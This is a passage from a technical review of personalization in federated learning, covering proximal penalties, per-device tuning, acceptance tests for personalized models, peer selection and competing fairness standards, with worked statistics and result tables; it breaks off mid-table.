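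Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. In the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, they also ran pFedMe at three strengths of proximal penalty. Average accuracy rose from 67.4% with the weakest penalty to 74.4% and then 77.3% with the strongest. Strengthening the penalty recovered most of the accuracy lost to personalization, but the shared model was still more accurate, at 80.4%.

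### Matching the strength to the amount of data

One improvement is to give devices with little data a stronger penalty. In the keyboard example, w = n/(n + 20) gives the lowest average error for phones with n messages. The table compares this rule with using w = 0.5 for every phone.

| Messages per phone | w under the rule | Average error, w = 0.5 | Average error, rule | Phones hurt in expectation, w = 0.5 | Phones hurt in expectation, rule |
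|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 75% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 44% | 44% |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 23% | 32% |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 14% | 23% |

If a federation has equal numbers of all four kinds of phone, the rule lowers the average error from 0.58 to 0.40, but the share of phones that are hurt falls only from 39% to 37%. Phones with few messages do better because their models move less. The models on phones with many messages now move further, which is right for most of them but hurts more of the owners who were already close to average.

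The rule reduces the expected loss, averaged over all phones, from 0.16 to 0.04, mostly because phones with five messages no longer make large adjustments based on so little data. It can't eliminate the losses, because the amount of data on a phone indicates how reliable its average is but not how unusual its owner is.

In the keyboard example, the best λ is 20/(n · v), where v is the variance of the true averages across owners, so the penalty should weaken as either the data or the differences between owners increase. Yu and colleagues found a similar condition for more general models with a proximal penalty. If R is the largest distance of any device's best parameters from the mean, λ should be large when R is below about 1/√n, and at most a constant divided by nR² when R is above it. Both v and R describe the federation as a whole, so neither shows whether a particular device is typical.

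*Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* proposes FedGRC, which applies the idea separately to each class of image. The shared network turns each photo into features, and the classifier chooses the class whose average features are closest. A device may adjust these class averages to its own photos, but FedGRC pulls each one toward the shared average by an amount that depends on how many photos of that class the device has. If it has none, the class keeps the shared average. This is a sensible way to avoid forgetting rare classes, but the setting that controls the pull is the same for all devices and classes. Two devices with 30 dog photos each therefore face the same pull, even if one has ordinary dogs and the other has only greyhounds.

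### Learning rates and tuning for each device

Weight decay and dropout aren't the only ways to restrain fine-tuning. A device can also take smaller steps, or fewer of them. In the keyboard example, if each step covers a fraction η of the remaining distance to the local average, then after k steps

w = 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ

so a small learning rate (the size of the steps) acts like a strong proximal penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning even adjusts w to the amount of data by accident, because a device that passes through its data a fixed number of times takes more steps when it has more examples. With η = 0.16 and batches of five, one pass through 20 messages gives w = 0.50, and one pass through 80 gives w = 0.94.

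The keyboard experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. A learning rate of 1.0 reached the best performance with very little text. At 0.1, the improvement levelled off only among the phones with the most text, presumably because smaller steps need more data to cover the same distance.

If the learning rate acts like a penalty, the best rate for the average should differ from the best rate for avoiding losses. In the Motley benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that average accuracy was highest at a moderately large fine-tuning learning rate, while a small rate hurt the fewest devices. This supports the explanation above but weakens the pessimistic reading of the dropout and weight-decay results. Some published losses were avoidable if researchers tuned for the average when another setting would have hurt fewer devices.

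The direction of the effect isn't entirely clear, though. In their worked example, a learning rate of 0.1 gave higher average accuracy and 0.25 hurt fewer devices, which is the opposite of their general statement. Both findings could be right, because the number of passes also varied in these experiments, and a larger rate with fewer passes may move a model less in total. For Stack Overflow, they tried six learning rates between 0.1 and 10, and the lowest, 0.1, gave the best average accuracy. An even lower rate might have hurt fewer devices and might also have raised the average.

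Letting each device choose its own fine-tuning settings did worse on Stack Overflow than using common settings. The same happened when Wu and colleagues let each device choose how much weight the nearest-neighbour method gives to that device's own examples. They attribute this to the small amount of data on each device.

A rough calculation shows how hard the choice is. Suppose that two settings lead to different results on 5% of a device's predictions, and that one is truly better by 0.5 pp. With 80 held-back examples, the standard error of the measured difference is

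√(0.05 / 80) = 0.025

or 2.5 pp, five times the difference itself. The device would choose the worse setting about 42% of the time. With 2,000 examples the standard error is 0.5 pp, and the device would still choose wrongly about 16% of the time. Holding back examples also leaves fewer to train on.

On Motley's brain scans, where institutions have thousands of images each on average, separate settings for each institution worked better than shared ones. Using one regularization strength for everyone is therefore a limitation that participants with enough data can overcome, but the devices most at risk tend to have the least data.

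### Where a proximal penalty did help

*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* provides the most favourable evidence for regularization. It compares fine-tuning the shared model on each device with and without a proximal penalty of strength 0.01. The penalty raised average accuracy on the devices' own data in all seven settings. It also raised accuracy on other devices' data, often by more.

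| Dataset | Benefit of the penalty on own data | Benefit of the penalty on other devices' data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C (corrupted photos, 10 classes) | 7.3 pp | 9.4 pp |
| CIFAR100-C (corrupted photos, 100 classes) | 7.3 pp | 5.5 pp |
| Digit5 (digits from different sources) | 0.9 pp | 13.5 pp |
| DomainNet (pictures in different styles) | 2.3 pp | 13.6 pp |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.3 pp | 0.4 pp |
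| CelebA (faces) | 3.2 pp | 7.4 pp |
| CIFAR-10 (different mixes of classes) | 2.6 pp | 0.8 pp |

Some of the gains on devices' own data are within the variation between the three runs, particularly for the chest X-rays and Digit5, but the gains on corrupted photos are far larger than that variation. Sparse fine-tuning, which restrains the model by updating only some of its parameters, also beat plain fine-tuning on devices' own data in all seven settings.

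The penalty slowed the loss of general ability but didn't stop it. At every strength tested on CIFAR100-C, Digit5 and the chest X-rays, accuracy on other devices' data kept falling as training went on. Lower learning rates didn't prevent this either. These results are evidence of forgetting, but they don't show whether any device ended up worse off.

Pillutla and colleagues saw no such benefit from a proximal penalty. Their version of Ditto, which added this penalty to fine-tuning, had the same average accuracy as plain fine-tuning on all three tasks scored by accuracy. At face value, this suggests that proximal penalties do not help.

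A more likely explanation is that the penalty was too weak to have much effect. At each training step, it reduces the model's distance from the shared model by a fraction roughly equal to the learning rate times λ. On the landmark photos, the learning rate was 0.001 and the chosen λ was 0.1, so the penalty undid about 0.01% of the distance per step, or about 0.1% over the roughly ten steps an average device took. Even λ = 1, the strongest penalty considered, would have undone only about 1%. On Stack Overflow, the total for the chosen λ was also below 1%.

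The two studies also trained their models very differently. Pillutla and colleagues made five passes through each device's data with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The 2025 comparison used 15 passes with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the steps for each parameter. Longer training gives plain fine-tuning more opportunity to overfit, so a penalty has more overfitting to prevent. Part of the penalty's apparent benefit may therefore come from offsetting the effects of training too long, and stopping earlier might have done the same.

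The rise of 7 percentage points in average accuracy on devices' own data probably reduced the number of devices made worse off, though the 2025 comparison doesn't count them. But the dropout result shows how many losses can remain after the average improves.

### How few experiments test the claim

The direct evidence that weight decay and dropout leave many devices worse off comes from one paper, one dataset and one small language model. Pillutla and colleagues tested weight decay on adapters and dropout on the output layer, so their results don't compare the two treatments on the same personal parameters. The count of 193, like the count of 256, comes from short tests, so some of the 193 devices may not have had a worse model.

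No later study seems to have repeated either sweep and counted the devices that lost accuracy. The keyboard calculation gives good reason to expect the same general result elsewhere, because it depends on small samples and unknown differences between owners, not on anything specific to Stack Overflow. It doesn't predict how many devices would lose accuracy with a modern language model, or how much they would lose.

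A useful replication would include penalties stronger than the one that gives the best average. It would report the size of the losses as well as their number, and test each device on enough examples to separate real losses from chance. If large losses shrank as quickly as they do in the keyboard example, a federation could avoid most of the serious harm by giving up some average accuracy, though many devices would still lose a little.

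## Letting a device keep the shared model, and other remedies

A device that personalization has made less accurate can undo the loss by going back to the shared model, if it can detect the loss. Wang and colleagues proposed a gate for the Gboard keyboard that would accept or reject each phone's personalized model before the owner typed with it. Such a test works on one device at a time, whereas a stronger penalty restrains every device.

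### How an acceptance test works

The test has four steps:

1. Before training, the device sets aside m of its examples. In the keyboard experiment this was the newest fifth of the phone's text.
2. It fine-tunes a copy of the shared model on the rest.
3. It runs both models on the m examples and counts how many are newly right and how many newly wrong.
4. It switches to the personalized model only if

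(newly right − newly wrong) / m > t

where t is a margin of zero or more. Otherwise it keeps the shared model.

Phones in the 2019 experiment already did the first three steps and uploaded the result. Wang and colleagues wanted to use those uploads to choose both the training and acceptance settings. They wrote that a phone would get a personalized model "if and only if it makes the user's experience better". They did not cover live use, so they have no figures on how often the gate would make the right decision.

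In Motley, Wu and colleagues suggest two criteria: a device could fine-tune only if it has enough local data, or accept the fine-tuned model only if it beats the shared one by some margin. As a real example, they cite criteria that Sim and colleagues developed in 2021 for on-device speech recognition. Every device in Motley's experiments used its personalized model, so the loss rates of up to 40% were measured without any such criteria.

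A minimum amount of data is the easier criterion to apply, since it requires no held-out examples. In the earlier federation, equal numbers of phones hold 5, 20, 80 and 200 messages, and each moves halfway to its own average. Keeping the phones with five messages on the shared value lowers the proportion of phones hurt in expectation from 39% to 20%, and the average error from 0.58 to 0.52. Also keeping the phones with 20 messages on the shared value lowers the proportion to 9% but raises the average error to 0.65, which is worse than with no threshold. Many of the largest gains on Stack Overflow were also on devices with few examples, and a high threshold would prevent those gains.

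### How often the test is wrong

The margin criterion looks at the device's own result, which is noisy. Assume, as before, that personalization changes 10.5% of predictions from right to wrong or back. With 100 held-out examples, a personalized model that is truly 2 pp worse has a measured change with a standard error of

√[ (0.105 − 0.02²) / 100 ] ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 pp. It therefore passes a test with no margin about 27% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing for other cases.

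| True accuracy change | 100 examples, no margin | 100 examples, 2 pp margin | 400 examples, no margin | 400 examples, 2 pp margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 pp | 6% | 1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| −2 pp | 27% | 11% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% | 11% |
| +2 pp | 73% | 50% | 89% | 50% |
| +5 pp | 94% | 83% | 99.9% | 97% |

(These figures use the normal approximation and count half of all ties as passes. If ties always fail, the 27% becomes about 22%.)

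A 2 pp margin cuts the chance of accepting the bad model from 27% to 11%, but it also rejects half of the models that are truly 2 pp better. Collecting 400 examples and using no margin gives the same 11% and still accepts 89% of those good models, so more data is better where it exists. To reduce the chance to 5% with no margin, a phone would need about 700 held-out words, or 3,500 stored words if it holds back one fifth. Correlation between words in the same sentence roughly doubles both numbers.

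The test is much better at catching large losses. Even with 100 examples, a model that is 5 percentage points worse passes only 6% of the time. This is probably the best argument for the test if the main concern is a few badly served devices.

### What the test does to the average

Whether an acceptance test helps a whole federation depends on how many devices truly lose accuracy. In the earlier illustration, the true changes averaged +1.5 pp with a standard deviation of 1.2 pp, so 10.6% of devices were truly worse off. With fresh held-out examples, the rules would have the following effects.

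| Rule | Devices that switch | Devices truly hurt | Average gain over all devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every device switches | 100% | 10.6% | 1.50 pp |
| Measured gain above 0, 100 examples | 67% | 4.5% | 1.15 pp |
| Measured gain above 0, 400 examples | 77% | 3.9% | 1.38 pp |
| Measured gain above 2 pp, 400 examples | 40% | 0.6% | 0.88 pp |

All three tests more than halve the number of hurt devices, and all three lower the average. The average falls because most devices in this federation really do gain, so a bad result on a short test is often just bad luck. A device that measures a loss of 2 pp on 400 examples has a 60% chance of having truly gained. Its best estimate combines its own result with the federation's average:

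0.36 × (−2) + 0.64 × 1.5 = +0.24 pp

The weight of 0.36 is the share of the variation in measured changes that is real rather than noise. The average is therefore highest when each device switches unless it measures a loss of more than about 2.7 pp. That rule keeps only 2% of devices on the shared model and leaves 9.4% actually worse off. As with the learning rate and the penalty, the federation has to choose a margin based on how much it values a higher average against fewer devices being hurt.

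Holding out examples for testing also leaves less data for training. In the message-length example, with the best w for each amount of data, training on n messages removes a fraction n/(n + 20) of the shared value's average error. Holding back a fifth of the messages reduces that benefit by 17% for a phone with 5 messages, 11% for one with 20 and 2% for one with 200. The phone with 20 messages would have only four for its test. It could retrain on all 20 after passing the test, but its owner would then be using an untested model. Holding back the newest text also keeps the owner's most recent habits out of the training data.

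Anyone evaluating an acceptance test needs a third set of examples, separate from those used to personalize the model and those used to decide whether to accept it. If each device reports its accuracy change on the examples it used for the decision, the measured share of devices hurt will always be zero, because every device that measured a loss has kept the shared model.

### A/B tests, and what Apple measured

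Pillutla and colleagues recommend A/B testing the deployed model to choose between the personalized and the shared version. An A/B test gives people one version or the other at random and compares the results in actual use. They recommend this because some devices gained in one training run and lost in another, so a result from an earlier run, or from similar devices, can't determine which version is better for a phone that has just received a new model.

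Live testing uses new data, so it leaves all the stored data for training and reflects any recent change in the owner's habits. It can also show things that stored text can't, such as whether the owner finds the suggestions annoying. But it is slow when each word tests only one model. If the two models are right on 25% and 23% of words, a phone needs about 350 words per model to match the precision of 100 words that test both. The owner also gets the worse model's suggestions for half of those 700 words. For next-word prediction, the phone can easily avoid this by running both models silently on everything the owner types and comparing them on the same words.

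*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Apple first built to personalize speech recognition. The server sends devices candidate settings for the personalization algorithm. A device builds versions of its system with those settings, tests them against the default system, and returns the accuracy figures. The server then chooses the next settings to try, and the final choice applies to everyone.

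Paulik and colleagues considered the results from any single device too uncertain to be useful, so they relied on aggregates over many devices. If one phone's result has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, averaging over 10,000 phones reduces it to about 0.03. But a precise average doesn't show which phones a setting hurts, so the system can find settings that work well overall without identifying those phones. The A/B experiments that Apple's application teams commonly ran before fully deploying new settings have the same limitation.

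The Apple system also shows why a phone may have few examples to test on. Its data store lets an application keep only a random sample of interactions, delete them after a set number of days, and overwrite the oldest once the store reaches a limit. These sensible privacy protections all reduce m.

The device also needs correct answers to test against. These are easy to get for app suggestions, because the phone can record which app the owner opened, but harder to get for dictation. Transcripts that owners have corrected by hand over-represent the mistakes they noticed, and ratings depend on owners' willingness to give them. Paulik and colleagues discuss two substitutes: transcripts from a slower, more accurate model, and the recognizer's own confidence in each word. An acceptance test based on either one would inherit its errors. For example, an overconfident personalized model could pass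 a confidence-based test without getting more words right.

### Choosing among ready-made models

A device can choose from a few models that the federation has trained instead of training its own. In HypCluster, one of the methods in Motley, the server sends out several models in each round. Each device picks the one with the lowest loss on its own data and helps train only that one. A device that joins later downloads all of the models and picks one the same way.

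This requires much less local data, because the device only has to choose between a few candidates. When Wu and colleagues cut the data for personalizing, HypCluster still performed well, unlike fine-tuning and the nearest-neighbour method. A wrong choice should also do limited damage, since every candidate was trained on data from many devices.

The gains over the shared model were mostly small. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, in which the server trains two ordinary shared models separately and each device picks one.

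| Average accuracy | Shared model | Choice of two HypCluster models | Choice of two ordinary shared models | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, characters | 84.4% | 89.7% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Stack Overflow, next word | 26.9% | 27.3% | 27.1% | 28.2% |
| Landmarks, photos | 56.4% | 57.3% | 56.4% | 77.3% |
| TedMulti, next word | 16.0% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 16.2% |

HypCluster does nearly as well as fine-tuning on handwriting but much worse on landmarks. One would expect it to do well on the school data, where a typical participant has about a hundred students. There, a choice of three models gave a lower average error (0.0112) than fine-tuning (0.0116) or the shared model (0.0130).

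Training several models together was difficult because all the devices often ended up choosing the same one, and the others stopped learning. Starting from models that had already received some ordinary training helped, but the problem could still occur, especially with more than two models. On Landmarks, 92% of devices chose the same model in the final system. Each round also requires as many downloads as there are models.

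Wu and colleagues don't report how many devices HypCluster hurts, so it is reasonable to guess that the method is safe, but they haven't shown it. A device can still end up worse off, because the original shared model isn't among the candidates. Adding it would let any device keep the shared model, and would turn the choice into an acceptance test with several challengers. With more challengers, it is more likely that one beats the shared model by luck, so the margin required to replace it should grow with their number.

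### Choosing whom to learn from

A device can also choose which other devices it learns from. Most methods for this look for devices with similar data or models. In *SP-CACW*, Kiselman and Levy (2026) argue that similarity is a poor guide to usefulness, because a slightly different device with clean data may help more than a very similar one with noisy data.

Their method trains a model for one target device. In each round, the other devices compute gradients for the target's current model. (A gradient is a list of numbers showing how the loss responds to each parameter.) The target updates its model with a weighted average of these gradients. In a simplified version of the problem, the best weight for peer i is

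αᵢ = max( 0, (λ − C₁bᵢ²) / (2C₂σᵢ²) )

where bᵢ is how far the peer's expected gradient lies from the target's, and σᵢ² is the noise in the peer's gradients. C₁ and C₂ are positive constants, and λ makes the weights add up to 1. A noisy peer gets a small weight, while a peer that differs too much gets exactly zero. The target doesn't know bᵢ, so the full method estimates it during training from a running average of the differences between the gradients.

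Kiselman and Levy compare SP-CACW mainly with other methods that personalize models or group similar devices. They also include the local-only model, which shows where negative transfer occurs.

| Target device's accuracy | Local-only | FedAMP (similar models) | Federated clustering | SP-CACW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, labels permuted between groups | 92.4% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Digits, rotated | 85.2% | 80.8% | 84.2% | 89.4% |
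| CIFAR-100 photos, less noise | 27.4% | 35.9% | 25.0% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 photos, more noise | 37.0% | 42.9% | 28.8% | 52.2% |
| Shakespeare, 15 devices | 47.2% | 48.6% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Shakespeare, 30 devices | 43.7% | 43.6% | 48.7% | 51.6% |

FedAMP, which favours peers with similar models, did clearly worse than the local-only model on both digit tasks. On the noisier photos, the target device reached only 34.9% even when it trained with exactly the devices in its own group, compared with 37.0% when it trained alone. SP-CACW beat the local-only model in all six settings.

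These results are averages over five runs for one designated device. They show that a device can benefit from choosing its peers, but not how many devices in a federation would. The main design also has every peer compute a gradient for the target in every round, which hospitals could manage more easily than phones, though Kiselman and Levy also describe a version that samples peers. FedDES, which had the lowest negative-transfer rates in the earlier comparison, makes a similar choice separately for each test example.

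### Filtering what a device receives

*FedeKD* (Nguyen, Wang and Ku, 2026) applies a filter to each example during training. Each device keeps a private model and shares a small proxy model. In each round, the proxy learns to imitate the private model, the server averages all the proxies, and the private model then trains on the device's own labels while also imitating the averaged proxy. The filter controls how strongly the private model imitates the averaged proxy.

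The filter starts from how much the two models disagree. If p and q are the probabilities that the private model and the proxy give to the possible answers, the disagreement is

E = ½ · [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] / [H(p) + H(q)]

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and H is entropy, which is high when a model is undecided. Two models that confidently contradict each other therefore get a high E. The device compares E with the average over the current batch of examples and sets the weight

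w = 1 / (1 + exp(z))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which E exceeds that average. An example with average disagreement gets a weight of 0.5, one that is a standard deviation above gets 0.27, and one that is a standard deviation below gets 0.73.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on six simulated devices, again with the local-only model as the reference. Unusually for this field, they report the average change, the tenth percentile and the worst change on any device. On clothing photos with the most uneven split, the worst-off device lost 2.1 pp with FedeKD, against 3.6 pp with FedType, an earlier method that also filters by example, and 77 pp with federated averaging. On retinal scans with the mildest split, the three losses were 2.6, 11.2 and 55 pp. FedeKD had the smallest worst-case loss in every setting. (With only six devices, the tenth percentile falls between the two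 worst results, so it adds little.)

It limited the damage but produced little benefit. In 11 of the 12 classification settings the average change was still slightly negative, by up to 0.8 pp, so the average device would have done a little better alone. On two tasks that predict the severity of eye disease, the average error fell in five of six settings, but the worst-off device still did worse than it would have alone. There is no count of the devices that were hurt. The huge losses under federated averaging also call for some caution, because every method trained for only five rounds, and hundreds or thousands are usual for phones.

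The filter's design may be part of the difficulty. It compares each example only with others in the same batch, so it can't reject the proxy altogether. Even on a device where the proxy is wrong about everything, examples with below-average disagreement still get weights above 0.5. Rewarding agreement is also odd, since a model has the least to learn where it already agrees with its teacher.

### Checking a remedy against a blind control

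Remedies of this kind can still leave a participant worse off. In *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* (September 2026), Kabgere and SS studied graph neural networks, which learn from items and the links between them, such as papers and their citations. They built a federation from three real citation networks and three synthetic ones. Participants shared the middle layers of the model and kept their own input and output layers. One participant with an unusually dense network reached 50% accuracy with a model trained on its own data alone, but 22% to 30% in the federation, depending on the training method.

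Kabgere and SS first looked for a way to predict which participants would lose. The most promising measures compared the structure of one participant's network with that of all the others, which requires no labels or training. A measure based on the number of links per item had a correlation of 0.90 with the loss among the six participants, but only 0.49 with twenty participants. The correlation for a second measure, based on the network's spectrum, fell from 0.97 to 0.15. When they changed only the links, they found that the first measure had no significant effect on the loss. A good predictor would let a federation exempt vulnerable participants without held-out data, but these measures aren't yet reliable enough.

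They then tried to use the measures in a remedy, adjusting the strength of FedProx's proximal penalty to how unusual each participant was. Their first version relaxed the penalty for unusual participants and lowered average accuracy. Strengthening it for them worked better. After a systematic search, with a first check on random seeds they had not used for tuning, the adaptive penalty reached 76.2% accuracy, against 71.8% for a fixed one, a highly significant difference over ten runs.

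The adaptive version had an average penalty strength of 0.68, while the fixed penalty it had beaten was 0.02. Kabgere and SS therefore gave every participant a penalty of 0.68, regardless of its network, and accuracy was 76.9%. The stronger penalty accounted for the whole improvement, and adapting it to each participant added nothing.

*FedeKD* could use the same control. Nguyen and colleagues show that their filter does much better than imitating the proxy at full strength on every example. But the filter's weights centre on 0.5, so it also roughly halves the strength of imitation, and weaker imitation worked better in their tests with a milder split. A fair comparison would give every example a weight of 0.5. None of the filters they tried based on other measures consistently matched theirs, which is some evidence that the choice of examples matters.

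The matching control for an acceptance test keeps the same number of devices on the shared model but picks them at random. In the illustration above, the test with 100 examples reduced the share of devices truly hurt from 10.6% to 4.5%. Letting a random 67% of devices switch to personalized models would reduce it to 7.1%, so more than half of the improvement comes from personalizing fewer devices. With 400 examples, the test leaves 3.9% hurt and the random control leaves 8.2%, so only about a third of the improvement comes from personalizing fewer devices.

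## What fairness across devices requires, and what it costs

Most of the remedies above give up some of the average gain so that fewer devices end up worse off. How much a federation should give up depends on what fairness to each device requires, and researchers disagree about that. They use at least four standards of fairness, and a method can meet one while violating another.

### Four standards

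The most common standard of fairness is similar accuracy on every device. In their work on Ditto, Li and colleagues call one model fairer than another if its test losses have a smaller standard deviation across devices. Wu and colleagues judge fairness by the spread of accuracies in the same way. The best argument for this standard is that everyone contributes data to a common product, so nobody should get a much worse keyboard because their dialect is rare. But a model that is equally bad for everybody also has a spread of zero, so *FAIRVAR* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025) compares spreads only among models whose average loss is within a set tolerance of the best.

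Other researchers want the best possible result for the worst-off device. In 2019, Mohri and two colleagues introduced agnostic federated learning (AFL), a training method that minimizes the largest loss on any device. John Rawls made the best-known argument for such a rule when writing about the basic institutions of a society. He argued that the people who do worst under an arrangement have the strongest claim to a better one. Unlike equal accuracy, this standard justifies making a good model worse only if doing so helps the worst-off device.

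However, a device may have the lowest accuracy because its data are bad. Li and colleagues tested TERM, a method that gives extra weight to devices with high losses, on photos of clothing. When 20% of devices had random labels, accuracy on the other devices fell from 90.9% to 75.1%. With ordinary federated averaging, it fell only from 91.1% to 89.7%.

Pillutla and colleagues hold a third standard, that no device should do worse than it would with the shared model. Their ideal method raises test accuracy on most devices and lowers it on none. This standard suits an owner whose keyboard already works, because taking accuracy away from someone seems to need more justification than failing to add it.

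The weakness of this standard is its baseline. A company that shipped personalized models from the start would have taken nothing away from anybody, even though each phone would end up with the same model as if the company had switched from a shared one. A bad shared model also makes the standard easy to meet. In one of the attacks that Li and colleagues simulated, malicious devices reduced the shared model's accuracy to 27.5%, while Ditto's personalized models averaged 87.3%. Hardly any device could have done worse with its personalized model than with that shared one, but this is weak evidence in favour of the federation.

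Under the remaining standard, each device should get a fair gain over what it could achieve alone. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026) argue for this standard in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* because participants remain self-interested. A hospital, for example, contributes data and computing time, and it can leave. At a minimum, then, it should suffer no negative transfer. Under a stricter version, every participant should gain about the same amount.

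### Whether personalization makes devices more equal

Li and colleagues argue that personalization promotes fairness because devices with unusual data depend less on a model that suits the majority. Their results on two image datasets support this if fairness means similar accuracy across devices.

| Average accuracy (spread) | Clothing photos | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 91.1% (8 pp) | 80.4% (11 pp) |
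| Local-only models | 87.6% (10 pp) | 62.8% (15 pp) |
| TERM | 90.9% (7 pp) | 80.9% (11 pp) |
| Ditto | 94.3% (6 pp) | 83.4% (9 pp) |

The local-only models have the largest spread on both datasets, so depending less on the shared model doesn't by itself make devices more equal. Ditto does better because it combines the shared model with each device's own data. The effect was much smaller on photos of celebrities' faces, where the average rose from 91.1% to 91.4% and the spread fell from 19 to 18 percentage points.

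In Motley, fine-tuning reduced the spread in accuracy across devices on handwritten characters from 10 to 6 percentage points, but 5.2% of devices lost accuracy. Fine-tuning therefore came closer than the shared model to the standard of similar accuracy, but it violated the standard that no device should lose. Chance probably accounts for some of the losses, since a typical device had only about 100 test characters. On Stack Overflow, 14% of devices lost accuracy while the spread stayed at 3 percentage points, so the spread did not reveal those losses.

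A smaller spread can also be a by-product of higher accuracy. Fine-tuning cut the average error on Motley's handwritten characters from 15.6% to 9.7%, a fall of 38%. The spread fell from 10 to about 6 percentage points, as it would have if every device's error rate had fallen by 38%. The devices with the highest error rates didn't need to improve by a larger proportion than the others. On Landmarks, the error fell by 48% but the spread by only 31%.

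Li and colleagues also analysed a simplified problem equivalent to the keyboard example. They proved that, with no malicious devices, the proximal penalty strength that minimises average error also makes errors as equal as Ditto can make them. For phones with 20 messages, this penalty puts each phone's value halfway between the shared value and its local average.

The two goals coincide because the phones' errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. The variance of that curve determines both the average squared error and how widely the squared errors vary. Moving halfway reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5, so the average squared error halves, and the standard deviation of the squared errors across phones also halves, from 1.41 to 0.71. But this setting, the most equal version of Ditto, also gives 44% of phones a higher expected error than the shared value does, even though the mathematics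 suits Ditto best in this case.

### Training that favours devices with high losses

A federation can also try to make the shared model fairer before anyone personalizes it. The best-known method is q-FFL, which minimizes

Σᵢ (pᵢ / (q + 1)) · Fᵢ(w)^(q+1)

where pᵢ is the device's share of the data and Fᵢ is its loss. At q = 0 this is ordinary federated averaging. With a larger q, a device's influence on training grows with the q-th power of its loss, so at q = 10 a device whose loss is 20% higher than another's has about six times as much influence. TERM does something similar with an exponential function.

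*Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?* tests whether this leaves fewer devices below their local-only models. For predicting words in Reddit posts, it made almost no difference. Of about 18,500 devices, 53 did worse with the ordinary shared model than alone, and 50 did so with a mild version of q-FFL (q = 0.1). A stronger version (q = 5) slightly reduced the spread in accuracy, from 3.0 to 2.8 percentage points. It did so by lowering accuracy across devices, from 18.6% to 14.8% on average and from 14.8% to 11.7% for the worst tenth.

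On handwritten characters the conflict between standards was sharper.

| 350 devices, handwritten characters | Federated averaging | q-FFL (q = 10) | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 75.3% | 76.6% | 69.1% |
| Spread | 20.8 pp | 17.9 pp | 20.4 pp |
| Accuracy of the worst tenth | 35.7% | 42.1% | 33.5% |
| Devices below their local-only model | 16 | 39 | 56 |
| The same after local adaptation | 16–17 | 12–14 | 15 |

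As the first three rows show, q-FFL raised average accuracy, reduced the spread, and improved accuracy for the worst tenth of devices by more than 6 pp. But it also more than doubled the number of devices that would have done better alone. Among the tenth of devices with the least to gain from the federation, the shared model went from 2.7 pp better than the local-only model to 14.8 pp worse.

All of these devices could train very accurate models on their own. The researchers suggest that giving extra weight to devices with high losses pulls the shared model away from devices that are easy to serve. The devices averaged only about 23 test characters each, so many individual comparisons are unreliable, but a shift of 17 percentage points in the worst tenth is too large to dismiss.

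Local adaptation then removed most of the harm (last row). A device that could train a good model alone has enough data to correct a shared model that fits it poorly. Starting from a fair method gave little advantage, because ordinary federated averaging followed by adaptation left almost as few devices worse off.

Kharaghani and colleagues compared penalties that target inequality more directly. The first adds the variance of the devices' losses to the objective:

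F(w) + (λ / 2n) · Σᵢ (Fᵢ(w) − F(w))²

where F is now the plain average over n devices. Their own proposal penalizes differences between the devices' gradients instead:

F(w) + (γ / 2n) · Σᵢ ‖∇Fᵢ(w) − ∇F(w)‖²

A device's gradient ∇Fᵢ gives the direction in which its loss changes fastest. Once training on the average loss has converged, the gradients average to zero. If they are also all equal, each must be zero, so no device could reduce its own training loss by making a small change to the shared model. The second penalty therefore steers training toward a shared model that devices would gain little from fine-tuning.

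On CIFAR-10 with the most uneven split, one version of the gradient penalty raised average accuracy from 90.3% to 92.2% and reduced the variance in accuracy across devices from 1.16 to 0.73. On CIFAR-100, the other version raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 69.2%, but the variance fell only from 0.88 to 0.79, a drop that could be due to chance. Neither version made a noticeable difference on simple handwritten digits. Penalizing the variance of the losses had smaller effects overall than penalizing the gradients.

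AFL, the method designed for the worst-off device, gave the most unequal results in several of these tests. On the same CIFAR-100 split, its average accuracy was 57.5% and its variance was 4.94, more than five times that of federated averaging. However, it had the best average of all methods on one CIFAR-10 split. The main comparison covers only averages and variances, so the worst device may still have gained.

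### Equal gains over training alone

Methods that aim for equal losses can hold back devices with easier data. If every device must have the same loss, none can have a lower loss than the lowest achievable on the device with the hardest data. A phone whose owner writes clearly would have to misread as many characters as one whose owner scribbles.

Erraji and colleagues therefore compare each device with its own potential. They define a device's gap as

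rᵢ(w) = Fᵢ(w) − Fᵢ*

where Fᵢ* is the lowest loss that the device could reach alone. A negative gap means that the device gains from the federation. Their method, EAGLE, trains a shared model to minimize

average loss + 2λ · (variance of the gaps)

so a larger λ puts more emphasis on equal gaps. In practice the server changes how much each device counts in the next round. With K devices and an average gap of r̄, the weight of device i is

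1 + (4λK / (K − 1)) · (rᵢ − r̄)

A device that gains less than average gets more influence, and one that gains more gets less.

The weight can become negative. With five devices and λ = 3, this happens once a device's gap is about 0.07 below the average. The server then uses that device's data to make the shared model worse for that device. Philosophers call this problem levelling down, and have long objected to equality as a goal in itself because pursuing it can mean harming the better off even when nobody benefits.

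EAGLE showed the effect in a test on five devices with different shares of ambiguous handwritten digits.

| Method | Gap of worst-off device | Gap of best-off device | Variance of gaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | −0.083 | −0.877 | 0.081 | 88.9% |
| AFL | −0.016 | −0.822 | 0.083 | 88.2% |
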